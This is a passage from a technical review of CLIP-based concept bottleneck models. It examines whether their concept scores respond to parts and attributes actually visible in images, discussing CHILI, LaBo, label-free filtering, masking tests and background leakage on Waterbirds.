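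where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the images, and α controls how quickly the weight grows with overlap. A head that never overlaps the outlines gets a weight of 0. CHILI then splits each filtered map in two:

$$A^{\text{Object}}_{l,h}=w_{l,h}\,f_m(A_{l,h}),\qquad A^{\text{Context}}_{l,h}=(1-w_{l,h})\,f_m(A_{l,h})$$

The sum of the object parts over all heads, layers and patches is the object score, which replaces CLIP's similarity in the classifier.

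Invented numbers illustrate the intended effect. With only two heads and α = 2, an object head with an IoU of 0.6 on every image gets a weight of 0.70, while a context head with an IoU of 0.1 gets 0.18.

| Picture | Object head, "tail" | Context head, "tail" | Plain total | Object score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat with tail visible | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.053 |
| Cat's face only | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.029 |

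The plain total for the face is 87 per cent of the total for the whole cat. With CHILI it is about 54 per cent, so the two pictures are easier to tell apart.

This works only if the object head barely responds when the tail is missing, and nothing in the procedure ensures that. The images used to set the weights all contain the part, so the weights don't reflect how a head behaves when the part is absent. Each head also has a single weight for all concepts and patches. If a head with a high weight responds to a cat's face when the text is "tail", that response counts toward the object score.

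A patch's vector can also represent more than the part of the image at its position. Patches exchange information in the earlier layers, so by the last four layers the vector at the cat's ear may carry information about the whole cat. Kazmierczak and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores such indirect effects and assumes that each head has one role.

### Small gains in detection

The main test of CHILI measures whether its object score can separate images of a class that show a part from images of the same class that don't. Kazmierczak and colleagues compared CHILI with other methods, including Locate-Then-Correct (LTC), which Yeo, Mao and colleagues designed for misleading backgrounds (*Debiasing CLIP*, 2025). LTC uses images whose background conflicts with the class, such as a land bird in front of water, and finds the attention head that most influences the choice of class in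 each one. It labels heads as spurious if they dominate more often when CLIP is wrong, and as relevant to the class if they dominate more often when CLIP is right. It then replaces the output of each spurious head with that head's average over the dataset, and strengthens the relevant heads along directions derived from GPT-4o's descriptions of how the classes differ.

LTC did well on the problem it was made for. On Waterbirds, which shows land and water birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds, it raised worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the combination of bird and background that is classified least accurately) from 44.5–50.3 per cent to 71.3–74.6 per cent, depending on the CLIP model. It gained only 0.2 to 1.1 points on CounterAnimal, which has 45 ImageNet animal classes on backgrounds that make them harder to recognise. The spurious heads on Waterbirds also seemed to encode the link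 between bird and background more than the background itself. When Yeo and colleagues switched these heads off, CLIP named the background more accurately than when they switched off a different head.

The table gives the AUC for separating images with the part from images of the same class without it. Chance is 0.5.

| Score | MonumAI | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided attention map | 0.550 | 0.495 | 0.485 |
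| Isolated spikes only | 0.548 | 0.495 | 0.487 |
| LTC | 0.555 | 0.566 | 0.532 |
| CHILI | 0.587 | 0.596 | 0.533 |

CHILI had the highest AUC on all three datasets, but the improvement was modest. If only one of two ImageNet pictures of the same class shows the part, CHILI's score would be higher for that picture about 60 times in 100, compared with 50 for the undivided map. On birds, the figure is 53, the same as for LTC. Kazmierczak and colleagues attribute some of the remaining failures to the close-ups.

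Both methods do less well on parts than LTC did on backgrounds, and the underlying reason is probably that a part is harder to separate from its object than a background is. Different heads may respond to a bird and to the sea behind it. But a tail belongs to the bird, so a head that recognises orioles can contribute to "long tail" whether or not the tail is in view.

CHILI needs no further training, but it needs outlines of the parts. Kazmierczak and colleagues used one outline for each training image, and drawing them takes much of the labour that CLIP was meant to save. Anyone with that many outlines could also train a part detector on them, and the paper doesn't compare CHILI with one.

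CHILI also made CLIP's heat maps somewhat more accurate. For outlining whole ImageNet objects, the mean IoU rose from 57.1 per cent with the undivided map to 60.2 with CHILI, compared with 44.5 for Grad-CAM, a common heat-map method. For parts, it rose from 46.2 to 47.7. However, these scores measure how well a map locates a part that is in the picture, such as a tail, which is a different task from detecting that the part is missing.

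Using the object scores as concept scores in a CBM lowers accuracy only slightly, from 74.67 to 74.34 per cent on MonumAI, from 73.55 to 72.80 on ImageNet and from 65.05 to 64.90 on CUB. MonumAI has only 908 photographs, so its drop amounts to three pictures at most. Kazmierczak and colleagues conclude from the small loss on CUB that the object itself dominates the classifier's decisions there. The detection results suggest another explanation. CHILI's scores for bird parts still barely depend on whether the parts are visible (AUC 0.533), so the classifier may be using them to identify the species much as it did before. In that case, accuracy would have fallen so little because CHILI removed little of the shortcut.

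### Covering up a part

Covering part of a photograph and recomputing its scores avoids the problem with close-ups, because the framing stays the same. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested CBMs in this way. They define a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels that is enough to determine the concept. If *g* gives the concept scores and *M*(*x*, *j*) is the image *x* with the region of concept *j* covered, they compare

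$$|g(M(x,j))_j-g(x)_j|\quad\text{with}\quad|g(M(x,j'))_j-g(x)_j|$$

where *j′* is another concept whose region doesn't overlap that of *j*. Covering the tail should change the tail score a lot, and covering the head should leave it alone.

The table shows the average changes. The synthetic images contain triangles and squares at fixed positions. The COCO photographs show everyday scenes, and their concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons. "Label-free" is the model of Oikarinen and colleagues, which learns its concept scores from CLIP, while the ordinary CBMs learn theirs from concept labels.

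| Images and model | Change when the concept's own region is covered | Change when another concept's region is covered |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic shapes, ordinary CBM | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| COCO, ordinary CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| CUB, ordinary CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB, label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |

On CUB, covering one part of the bird changes that part's score about as much as covering a different part does. In one photograph, a black patch over the tail didn't change the predicted tail colour. Patches in the average colour of the training images gave similar results. Confident predictions about the tail still changed little when Raman and colleagues widened the patch to a radius of 30 per cent of the image's width, so the size of the patch doesn't explain the result.

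This agrees with the three-group test, but CLIP is not the only cause, since the ordinary CBM on CUB did nearly as badly without using CLIP. CUB also encourages this behaviour because the features of a bird's parts are correlated. Raman and colleagues suggest that models learn to infer the tail's colour from the chest, which is the only way to match the label when the tail is hidden. The majority labels that Koh and colleagues introduced would encourage this too, since they give every bird of a species the same tail colour.

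Raman and colleagues give a formal version of this argument. Suppose that a model already knows several other concepts perfectly, and that *s* of them are good clues to the missing one. Each clue holds in at least a share β of images, and when it holds, it predicts the missing concept with probability at least 1 − α. Some predictor that never looks at the missing concept's region then has an error of at most

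$$\alpha+(1-\beta)^s$$

With α = 0.05, β = 0.5 and five clues, the error is at most about 8 per cent. The second term is the chance that none of the clues holds, and it is this small only if the clues vary independently. The features of a bird species usually don't, so the bound is too low for CUB, but a model can still score well on concept accuracy without looking at the part.

A concept's score can depend on pixels outside the concept's region even when concepts are uncorrelated. In the synthetic images, the shape on the left gives no information about the shape on the right. Raman and colleagues searched for the change outside a concept's region that would alter its score the most. For a seven-layer network with perfect accuracy, they could move the score across its full range, from 0 to 1. However, the resulting images can be very unlike the training images, and the same network easily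 passed the masking test. The network is therefore vulnerable to deliberate manipulation, but this weakness may have little effect on ordinary pictures.

They advise training on more varied combinations of concepts, using smaller models, and choosing designs that represent a concept with more than one number. The evidence for the last suggestion is mixed. Concept embedding models, which use a vector for each concept, lowered the worst change in the search from 1.0 to 0.72. But on the same shapes, covering an unrelated region changed their scores by 0.355, almost as much as covering the right one (0.380). On CUB, the changes were 0.034 for an unrelated region and 0.035 for the right one.

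Other researchers have tried to design models that attend to the right part of the image. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) notes that label-free CBMs often respond to unrelated parts of the image. It trains a prototype, a representative vector, for each concept to tie the concept to a location. *SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that its model locates concepts much more faithfully than earlier models, with competitive accuracy.

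### Heat maps for one bird species

Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, report localisation figures that look far better than any of these. Their method, EZPC, learns a matrix *A* with one column per concept. Each column starts as CLIP's embedding of the phrase, and training adjusts it so that the concept scores reproduce CLIP's own predictions. For an image embedding *v* and the embedding *t* of a class name, concept *j* contributes

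$$s_j=(vA)_j\,(tA)_j$$

to the class score. The contribution is large when the concept fits both the picture and the class name. The factor for the class name is the same for every picture, so a concept that is typical of the class has an advantage even when the picture doesn't show it.

To test localisation, Ozdemir and colleagues divided each CUB photograph of an indigo bunting into a 7 × 7 grid and computed the score for "a blue-gray body" in every cell. The highest-scoring cell lay on the bird in 96.7 per cent of the photographs, compared with 1.7 per cent for the unrelated phrase "a red face". CUB has about sixty photographs per species, so these figures correspond to roughly 58 photographs and one photograph.

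This test is much easier than the one with three groups of images. It covers one species and one fitting concept, which describes most of the bird. The outlines show the whole bird, so a heat map that only located the bird would pass. A test for parts would check that the heat map for "long tail" highlights the tail when it is visible and nothing when it is out of view. The contrast with "a red face" resembles the comparison between classes, which plain CLIP scores also pass. Even for the fitting phrase, only about half of the total activation fell on the bird.

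The same paper includes explanations that cite absent things. For pictures that EZPC classified as "sea", the ten concepts with the largest contributions included a hammock and a paddleboard, and Ozdemir and colleagues note that neither was visible. They also tested whether the top concepts affect the prediction. On ImageNet pictures, removing the ten largest contributions changed the predicted class in 16.9 per cent of cases, compared with 1.4 per cent for ten random concepts. This is good evidence that the classifier uses the reported scores, but it doesn't show whether the concepts are in the picture.

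## Concept lists written from class names, and the filters applied to them

A classifier can rely on a concept absent from an image, such as a hammock in a picture of the sea, only if that concept is on its list. In many concept bottleneck models (CBMs), a language model writes the list from the class names, before anyone compares the phrases with images. The list therefore describes what members of a class usually look like and where people usually find them. Builders then filter the list, but mostly to remove phrases that are long, repetitive or too close to the class name. None of these filters removes a concept such as "tail" because the tail is out of frame in a particular photograph.

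### Describing the usual case

In the label-free method of Oikarinen and colleagues, GPT-3 receives two sample lists and the name of a new class, then lists that class's features. For "scuba diver", it listed a person wearing a scuba mask and breathing apparatus, a wet suit, flippers and a diving tank. The list describes a scuba diver well, but the flippers would be out of frame in a head-and-shoulders portrait. The list is based on the class name and not on any image, so it is the same for every photograph.

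LaBo, the method introduced in *Language in a Bottle*, prompts a language model with requests such as "describe what the axolotl looks like". It collects 500 sentences per class, and a smaller language model cuts them into short phrases. Some of these phrases describe nothing visible. The three phrases with the largest weights for the Arctic tern included "breeds in greenland, iceland, and northern russia", and those for the Barberton daisy included "named after the city of barberton".

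The same paper tested how often the phrases fit actual pictures, using the five phrases that the classifier weighted most heavily for each of 20 classes from each of 11 datasets. Annotators saw ten photographs of a class and selected those that a phrase described. On average, they selected 24.0 per cent of the photographs. The figure is low partly because annotators marked 8.0 per cent of the phrases as nonsensical and 10.2 per cent as containing unknown vocabulary, and because some of the datasets have very small, blurry images.

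### The same descriptions without the class name

Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, tested how much such descriptions contribute on their own. They worked with zero-shot classification, in which CLIP compares an image with texts about each class and nobody fits any weights. If $A_c$ is the set of texts for class *c*, *v* the image embedding and $t_j$ the embedding of text *j*, the class score is the average similarity:

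$$\text{score}(c)=\frac{1}{|A_c|}\sum_{j\in A_c}\cos(v,t_j)$$

The texts came from GPT-3 descriptions that Menon and Vondrick had collected for each ImageNet class. In their usual form, the texts start with the class name, as in "strawberry, which is red". CLIP classified 59.5 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly with these texts. Accuracy fell to 15.5 per cent when Gare and colleagues deleted the class name and kept the description.

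| Texts for each class | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 55.3% | 31.6% |
| Class name with GPT-3 descriptions | 59.5% | 33.8% |
| GPT-3 descriptions only | 15.5% | 9.6% |
| Five attributes chosen with images, from the GPT-3 descriptions | 19.4% | 10.6% |
| Five attributes chosen with images, from a larger pool | 23.8% | 14.4% |
| All the GPT-3 descriptions, weighted with images | 18.1% | 7.1% |
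| The whole larger pool, weighted with images | 45.5% | 19.4% |

The class name alone gives 55.3 per cent, so the descriptions add only about four points. Gare and colleagues also cite Roth and colleagues' finding that random words help about as much as descriptions when the class name stays in the text.

The accuracy of 15.5 per cent is well above the 0.1 per cent expected from random guessing among a thousand classes, so the descriptions carry some information. It does not measure how often CLIP hallucinates attributes, because many descriptions fit more than one class. Even a perfect detector of "four legs" would confuse hundreds of animals. But the result undermines the usual interpretation of these classifiers, that CLIP recognised a strawberry because it was small and red, since most of the accuracy came from class names such as "strawberry".

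A concept bottleneck model normally has no class names among its concepts, but its fitted weights can recover much of the accuracy lost by leaving them out. Gare and colleagues fitted a linear layer to CLIP's similarity scores between images and 1,024 attributes. It reached 71 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 73 per cent for a linear layer on the full image embedding. Fitting the weights does not change CLIP's similarity scores, so the attributes describe the images no better than before.

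### Red strawberries and colourless sketches

Gare and colleagues argue that the lists are wrong because they depend on the class name instead of the images. Their example is from ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the ImageNet classes. GPT-3 describes a strawberry as a small, red fruit, but every strawberry in that set is a colourless line drawing. The drawings match "red" poorly, which lowers the average score for "strawberry" relative to classes whose descriptions fit.

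To fix this, they compare a large pool of attributes with images of each class. They keep the attributes with the highest average similarity or, when they have labels, the largest weights in a fitted linear layer. For the sketched strawberries, the method picked words such as "heart-shaped" and "dotted".

When Gare and colleagues chose five attributes per class from the GPT-3 descriptions, accuracy without class names rose from 15.5 to 19.4 per cent. Choosing five from a larger pool, taken from two datasets of visual attributes, raised it by another 4.4 points. With no limit on the number of attributes, the larger pool raised accuracy from 18.1 to 45.5 per cent. These figures suggest that the vocabulary matters at least as much as the way attributes are selected, although Gare and colleagues conclude that the selection, not the vocabulary, makes them informative.

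The results on sketches are also a weaker test of the remedy than the strawberry example suggests. Gare and colleagues chose the attributes behind the table's accuracies using ImageNet photographs, then reused them on the sketches. With the full set of GPT-3 descriptions, the chosen attributes were less accurate on sketches than the original lists (7.1 against 9.6 per cent). They did use the sketches to find words for the overall style, such as "colorless" and "cartoon". Prompts such as "A cartoon photo of a strawberry" raised accuracy from 31.6 to 35.3 per cent, but "A photo of a strawberry", without a style word, already gave 33.3.

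Choosing concepts from images in this way corrects a list that describes the wrong kind of picture. Colour and style affect the whole picture, and CLIP's similarities respond to them well enough for the method to detect that sketches aren't red. The method is worse at detecting missing parts, because it ranks attributes by CLIP's similarity, which Kazmierczak and colleagues found hardly changes when a part goes out of view. If every cat in the target images were a face close-up, "tail" could still rank near the top.

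Attribute prompts don't solve the problem of unusual colours. Gare and colleagues collected web pictures of fruit and vegetables in unexpected colours, such as purple lemons and yellow eggplants. Plain CLIP scored 81.0 per cent on ordinary pictures and 51.3 per cent on these. Their attribute prompts raised the scores to 85.6 and 55.1 per cent, which left the gap at about 30 points. Editing the attribute lists by hand, for example by replacing "yellow" with "purple", brought small gains but didn't close the gap.

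### Descriptions that say nothing about the picture

The suspicion that CLIP benefits from descriptions for reasons other than their visual content is older. Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach (2024), in *If CLIP Could Talk*, trained a language model to write the descriptions that CLIP and six similar models match most strongly to images. For a description *d* of a class with images *D*, the training reward was

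$$R(d)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\tau\cos\big(\Phi_I(x),\Phi_T(d)\big)-\beta\,\text{KL}$$

where $\Phi_I$ and $\Phi_T$ are the image and text encoders and τ is a scaling constant. The KL term, weighted by β, penalises the language model for drifting too far from its original way of writing, which keeps the descriptions readable.

The experiment covered seven models on six datasets of birds, flowers, pets, dogs, aircraft and cars. In 33 of the 42 combinations, the new descriptions classified images better than a standard set of 80 generic phrases. ChatGPT then sorted the descriptions by whether they contained any information about the class. In 26 of the 33 cases, uninformative descriptions such as "Click to enlarge photo of [class name]" either produced nearly all the improvement or contributed considerably to it.

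Informative descriptions often had no visual content. They helped on their own in 19 cases, and non-visual facts such as a habitat were a major cause of the improvement in 15 of these. CLIP's accuracy on flowers was 63.3 per cent with the generic phrases, 66.9 per cent with visual descriptions and 73.5 per cent with non-visual ones.

These descriptions usually included the class name, so part of the gain may come from wording that resembles web captions. In support of this, adding "Click to enlarge" to a plain prompt raised SigLIP's accuracy on dogs from 77.2 to 78.2 per cent, though CLIP's fell slightly. ChatGPT's sorting also matched the researchers' judgement only 86 to 88 per cent of the time. Still, the result for flowers helps explain how "breeds in greenland" could receive a large weight in a bird classifier. A method that keeps whatever improves accuracy will keep a phrase that helps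 CLIP pick out a class, even if the phrase doesn't refer to anything in the picture.

### How LaBo chooses among its phrases

LaBo deletes class names from its phrases by matching strings. This prevents explanations such as "a hen, because it is a hen", but it leaves phrases that help identify the class without naming it. The phrase about Greenland, for example, contains no part of "Arctic tern" but still narrows the class to a few species.

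LaBo then chooses up to 50 phrases per class. Its selection rule rewards coverage, so that the phrases differ from one another, and discriminability, so that each phrase fits few classes. To measure discriminability, LaBo averages CLIP's similarity between a phrase *k* and the training images of each class *y*, and divides by the total over all classes to get shares $p(y\mid k)$. The score is

$$D(k)=\sum_y p(y\mid k)\,\log p(y\mid k)$$

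which is highest when one class has nearly the whole share. Suppose that "tail" has an average similarity of 0.23 with cat pictures and 0.15 with car pictures. The shares are 0.61 and 0.39, and *D* is about −0.671. A phrase that fitted both classes equally would score −0.693, so LaBo prefers "tail". Every number in this invented example could be the same if all the cat pictures were close-ups of faces. The rule looks for phrases that separate classes, and a phrase can do that through association alone.

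Annotators also looked at the ten images that CLIP ranked highest for each phrase and found that, on average, the phrase applied to 14.1 per cent of them. The figure was 22.5 per cent for phrases chosen at random from GPT-3's output, so LaBo's selection rule made the match between phrases and images worse on average, although it improved the match on ImageNet. The paper suggests that the rule favours more specific phrases, which are harder for CLIP to match to images. The low figure could also arise if the rule favours phrases that CLIP associates with a class. To separate these explanations, annotators would have to judge images of the same class with and without the named feature.

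### The five filters of the label-free method

Oikarinen and colleagues apply five filters and list the concepts each one removed in a run on CIFAR-10. GPT-3 produced 177 concepts for the ten classes, and 142 remained after filtering.

| Filter | A concept goes if | Deleted from the CIFAR-10 list | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | it has more than 30 characters | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" and two others | 174 |
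| Similarity to a class name | its text similarity to any class exceeds 0.85 | "a cat", "vehicle", "truck driver" and seven others | 164 |
| Similarity to another concept | its text similarity to a concept already on the list exceeds 0.9 | "the ocean", "a street", "a food bowl" and seven others | 154 |
| Low CLIP activation | its five highest image similarities average below 0.25 | "a mechanic", "passengers", "legs" and four others | 147 |
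| Poor projection | the trained neuron's agreement with CLIP is below 0.45 | "a bed", "a coffee mug", "a crew", "a house" and "a wheel" | 142 |

The cutoff for CLIP activation is 0.25 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 0.26 for the CUB bird dataset, and 0.28 for ImageNet and the scene dataset Places365. Oikarinen and colleagues chose these values mainly by trial and error.

The length filter keeps explanations easy to read. "Tail" has four letters, so it passes. The filter deleted three phrases, including one about white spots "in some cases", a qualifier that meant the feature isn't always present.

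The class-name similarity filter combines similarities from CLIP's text encoder and a general sentence encoder. It removes near-synonyms that LaBo's string matching would miss, such as "vehicle" for "automobile". But a concept can be strongly associated with a class without being close to its name in meaning, as "whiskers", "tail" and "bowl" are with "cat".

**Similarity to another concept.** This filter keeps one concept from each similar pair. It removed "the ocean" because the list already had "the sea", and "a food bowl" because the list had "a bowl". Both "the sea" and "a bowl" passed the later filters and stayed in the final list. They probably came from the prompt that asks for things commonly seen around a class. A cat classifier could therefore still rely on "a bowl" when the picture doesn't contain one.

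**Low CLIP activation.** Oikarinen and colleagues describe this filter as removing concepts that are not present in the training data, but it measures presence by CLIP's own similarity scores. If CLIP gives "a bowl" a high score on pictures of cats without bowls, those scores count as evidence that the dataset contains bowls. The filter also seems to have removed concepts that were present. It deleted "legs" and "long legs", although CIFAR-10 has classes for horses and deer. The images are only 32 pixels wide, and Oikarinen and colleagues note that CLIP's similarities tend to be low at that resolution.

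Even a filter with perfect knowledge of the dataset would not prevent wrong concept scores on individual images. The rule averages a concept's five highest similarities among 50,000 training images, so five good matches can keep it on the list regardless of the other 49,995. "Tail" should pass because many cats in the training set have visible tails, but its score can still be wrong for a particular close-up of a cat's face.

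**Poor projection.** The last filter runs after training and checks how closely each concept's neuron follows CLIP's scores. Let $\bar q$ be the neuron's outputs on a set of images and $\bar P$ CLIP's scores on the same images, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their agreement is

$$\text{sim}=\frac{\bar q^{\,3}\cdot\bar P^{\,3}}{\lVert\bar q^{\,3}\rVert\,\lVert\bar P^{\,3}\rVert}$$

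where the cube applies to each entry and gives the highest and lowest scores more influence. A concept stays if this value is at least 0.45 on validation images. A neuron that copied CLIP perfectly, including every mistake about tails, would score 1. The filter may even favour such mistakes. An image network trained to recognise classes has features that separate cats from cars, so a score that follows the class should be easier to copy than one that follows a small part in and out of view.

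### The bed in the automobile classifier

To show the filters' effect, Oikarinen and colleagues compared the weights for "automobile" in two CIFAR-10 models, one with the filters and one without. With the filters, four wheels and a steering wheel had the largest weights. Without them, the three largest weights belonged to "cars", "car" and "a car", and "a bed" had a small positive weight. They call the bed concept unrelated and say that one of the last two filters should remove it.

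In the run that Oikarinen and colleagues list, "a bed" passed the CLIP activation filter, and only the projection filter removed it. Its five highest CLIP similarities therefore averaged at least 0.25 on CIFAR-10, which they say has no beds. This looks like a false detection that the activation filter accepted. However, CIFAR-10 has a truck class, and the cargo area of a pickup truck is also called a bed, so if CLIP was responding to trucks, its match was partly right. In either case, the projection filter removed the concept because the neuron reproduced CLIP's scores poorly. The concept would have stayed if the neuron had reproduced them more closely.

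Turning off one filter at a time shows roughly how much each contributes. An ImageNet run left 4,380 concepts with all five filters, 6,515 without the check for similar concepts, 4,478 without the activation filter, and 4,462 without the projection filter. The last two filters, which check whether a concept is present in the images, each removed about 2 per cent of the concepts that the other filters left in, though some concepts may fail both and so be missed by this comparison. Accuracy hardly changed. On CIFAR-10 it was 86.3 per cent with all five filters and 86.6 with none, so accuracy doesn't show whether the filters removed the right concepts.

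### What the filters leave behind

Oikarinen and colleagues describe false concept scores as one of four kinds of error their finished model makes. For one ImageNet picture of a strainer, the score for "a hat" was 2.7 standard deviations above its average, which they judged incorrect. The model predicted "poke bonnet", a type of hat, but the prediction changed to "strainer" when they set the hat score to 0. Hats appear in ImageNet, so a filter that removes concepts absent from the dataset would not remove this one. They say such scores are hard to correct within the network that produces them, because it is mostly a black box, and suggest intervening on individual images.

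Their user study is more favourable. For each of 4,505 concept neurons in the ImageNet model, three online workers rated whether the concept's name matched the ten highest-scoring validation images. Workers agreed or strongly agreed in 76.4 per cent of ratings, compared with 65.2 per cent for neurons of an ordinary network with automatically generated names. Four of the researchers repeated the test on smaller samples without knowing which model each neuron came from. Their ratings averaged 3.66 out of 5, compared with 3.93 from the workers, but they also preferred the concept neurons.

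These ratings are much better than the 14.1 per cent for LaBo, but the tasks differed. LaBo's annotators judged each image separately, while the workers in the label-free study gave one rating for ten images together. LaBo's phrases were also often longer and more specific. Both tests used the highest-scoring images, where a concept is most likely to be visible. Such tests would rarely include a case like the hat on the strainer, which is a false score on an image that may be far from the top ten.

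### Class names with two meanings

If a class name is ambiguous, the whole list may describe the wrong thing. When LaBo prompted GPT-3 about the flower "bird of paradise", GPT-3 described birds, so LaBo adjusted its prompts to prevent this. Oikarinen and colleagues had a related problem with ConceptNet, which has few entries for names of several words. For the great white shark, they had to look up "great", "white" and "shark" separately. On the CUB birds, whose names include "groove-billed ani", the model reached 2.2 per cent accuracy with ConceptNet's concepts, compared with 74.3 per cent with GPT-3's.

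Ambiguous class names can also cause errors after the concept list is complete. Sammani and colleagues used the 20,000 most common English words as concepts, so no language model wrote concepts for the classes. For "drake", a male duck, their model's top concepts included "Rihanna", "Robbie" and "lyric", because the text encoder associated the word more strongly with the musician Drake than with the bird. For the African grey, a parrot, the top concepts included "ethiopian", "tanzania", "purple" and "blue", which relate to the words "African" and "grey". The model uses a general text encoder instead of CLIP's, but Sammani and colleagues say that CLIP-based CBMs have the same problem.

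In mitigation, they note that "duck" is still among the top concepts for the drake and that the wrong associations account for only about 0.01 per cent of the prediction score. They add that the problem is much less severe with a tailored list, such as the one Oikarinen and colleagues made for ImageNet.

The figure of 0.01 per cent is less reassuring than it seems, because even a correct word may supply very little when the list is so long. If 20,000 words contributed equally, each would supply 0.005 per cent. It would be more useful to compare the figure with the share that "duck" supplies. A small share does mean that the musicians are unlikely to change the predicted class, but a user who asks why the model chose "drake" sees the top concepts, and some of those are wrong.

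The point about tailored lists is stronger, since a list written for ImageNet classes is unlikely to include "Rihanna". But tailoring may reduce accuracy. In four models, the general word list gave 79.3 to 86.4 per cent on ImageNet, and a list written by a language model gave 2.3 to 2.9 points less. Sammani and colleagues say that lists written by language models introduce many spurious correlations. The general list may also have an advantage because it is longer, since the label-free ImageNet model used only 4,505 concepts.

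Ambiguous concept names are probably easier to fix than concepts detected in photographs that don't show them. A builder can replace an ambiguous name with a more specific phrase, such as "male duck" for "drake", as with "crane" in the study by Dreyer and colleagues. But no rewording of "tail" will make the classifier detect tails only in photographs that show them.

### Filters in later models

Later models have changed these filters in different ways. *CEIR* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2023) followed the label-free method but deliberately added class-related concepts, reversing the filter against class names. It aimed to group unlabelled images, and leaving those concepts out made the groups slightly worse. Gare and colleagues (2026) removed only exact duplicates, punctuation and strings that contained a class name, and relied on the comparison with images for any further filtering. Sammani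 and colleagues used common words instead of class-specific lists in their main experiments.

Hu, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Vision Concept Transformers for Medical Diagnosis*, followed the original method more closely. They generated concepts for medical images, including skin lesions and CT scans, passed the concepts through a series of filters, and trained the concept layer to follow CLIP. Oikarinen and colleagues had advised against using their method this way where human concept labels exist, because it works best in domains where CLIP performs well.

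Hu and colleagues also changed what happens after the filters. An ordinary network classified 99.1 per cent of the skin-lesion images correctly and a label-free CBM 93.6 per cent. To recover the difference, they gave the final layer both the concept scores and the image features from which the scores came:

$$F(x)=\big[\,f(x),\;W_c f(x)\,\big]$$

The concept scores $W_c f(x)$ are a linear function of the image features *f*(*x*). If the final layer applies weights $W_1$ to the features and $W_2$ to the scores, its output is $(W_1+W_2W_c)f(x)$, which a linear layer could compute from the features alone. Deleting a concept from the list therefore removes no information from this model and only changes which words are available for the explanation.

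Their main concern is that a little noise in an image can change which concepts rank highest. They add random noise to the input, remove it with a diffusion model, and aim to keep most of the top *k* concepts the same. With $T_k$ as the set of top concepts, they measure the overlap between the original image and a noisy copy as

$$V_k=\frac{|T_k(\text{original})\cap T_k(\text{noisy})|}{k}$$

An overlap of 1 means the explanation includes the same concepts both times. Stability matters to a doctor who relies on an explanation, but a concept missing from the scan also counts as stable if it ranks highly in both versions.

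## Waterbirds: bird-part concepts that reveal the background

A filter can only select phrases by what they name, so a builder worried about backgrounds could allow only phrases about the birds themselves, such as beak shapes and wing colours. Kim and colleagues found that this did not keep the background out of a CLIP-based CBM. From CLIP's scores for 112 bird attributes, a second classifier could tell whether a bird was in front of land or water 72.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

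### Birds on the wrong background

The images came from Waterbirds, a dataset introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). Each image shows a bird cut out of a CUB photograph and pasted onto a new scene. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as puffins and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The water scenes show oceans and lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95 per cent of the birds of each kind have the matching background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the validation and test sets, half the birds of each kind are on land and half on water.

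The usual average accuracy for this dataset weights the four combinations of bird and background by their share of the training set. A classifier that ignored the bird and went only by the background would therefore average 95 per cent, with a worst-group accuracy of 0. An ordinary network that Sagawa and colleagues trained averaged 97.3 per cent but got only 60.0 per cent on its worst group. Their remedy, group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), looks for the model weights θ that minimise the loss ℓ on whichever group *g* has the highest loss:

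$$\min_\theta\,\max_g\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big]$$

With early stopping, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 86.0 per cent, but it requires a background label for every training image. Worst-group accuracy also depends heavily on training settings, so figures from different papers are hard to compare. For example, the same ordinary network scored 6.7 per cent after a single pass through the data.

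### Reading land or water from bird attributes

Kim and colleagues compared two CBMs that used the same 112 CUB attributes. The post-hoc CBM of Yuksekgonul and colleagues takes its concept scores from CLIP, while the other CBM learned its scores from human labels, like the original CBMs. They then trained a second classifier for each CBM to predict the background from the concept scores alone.

| Model | Background accuracy |
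|---|---|
| Ordinary network (ResNet-50) | 90.1% |
| Post-hoc CBM, CLIP scores | 72.8% |
| CBM trained on human labels | 53.0% |

These accuracies also give a minimum for how much information the scores contain. If land and water are equally common, a guess that is right with probability *a* requires at least

$$1+a\log_2 a+(1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

bits of information about the background, out of a possible 1. This comes to 0.16 bits for the CLIP scores, 0.53 for the ordinary network and 0.003 for the human-labelled CBM. These are lower bounds, so the last figure doesn't prove that the human-labelled scores are free of background information.

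The paper doesn't state which images the test used, but the 53.0 per cent suggests a balanced set. In the training images, the kind of bird predicts the background with 95 per cent accuracy, and the human-labelled CBM distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds very well. If the second classifier learned from those skewed images, it may have relied on the kind of bird, which doesn't predict the background in a balanced set. All three figures could then understate how easily the background can be inferred.

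A simplified calculation shows how the background can get into a score for "black wings". Suppose that the image embedding is $h=v+bu$, where *v* comes from the bird, *u* is a direction that separates water from land, and *b* is 1 for water and −1 for land. If $C_i$ is the text embedding of concept *i*, the post-hoc CBM's score is

$$\frac{\langle h,C_i\rangle}{\lVert C_i\rVert^2}=\frac{\langle v,C_i\rangle}{\lVert C_i\rVert^2}+b\,\frac{\langle u,C_i\rangle}{\lVert C_i\rVert^2}$$

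The background term is zero only if $C_i$ is exactly perpendicular to *u*. A small overlap may be too slight to notice in any one score, but a classifier with 112 scores can weight them so that the background terms add up. Someone who checks the list for backgrounds will find only beaks, wings and tails, and nothing to delete. Removing a few attributes would leave the background terms in all the others.

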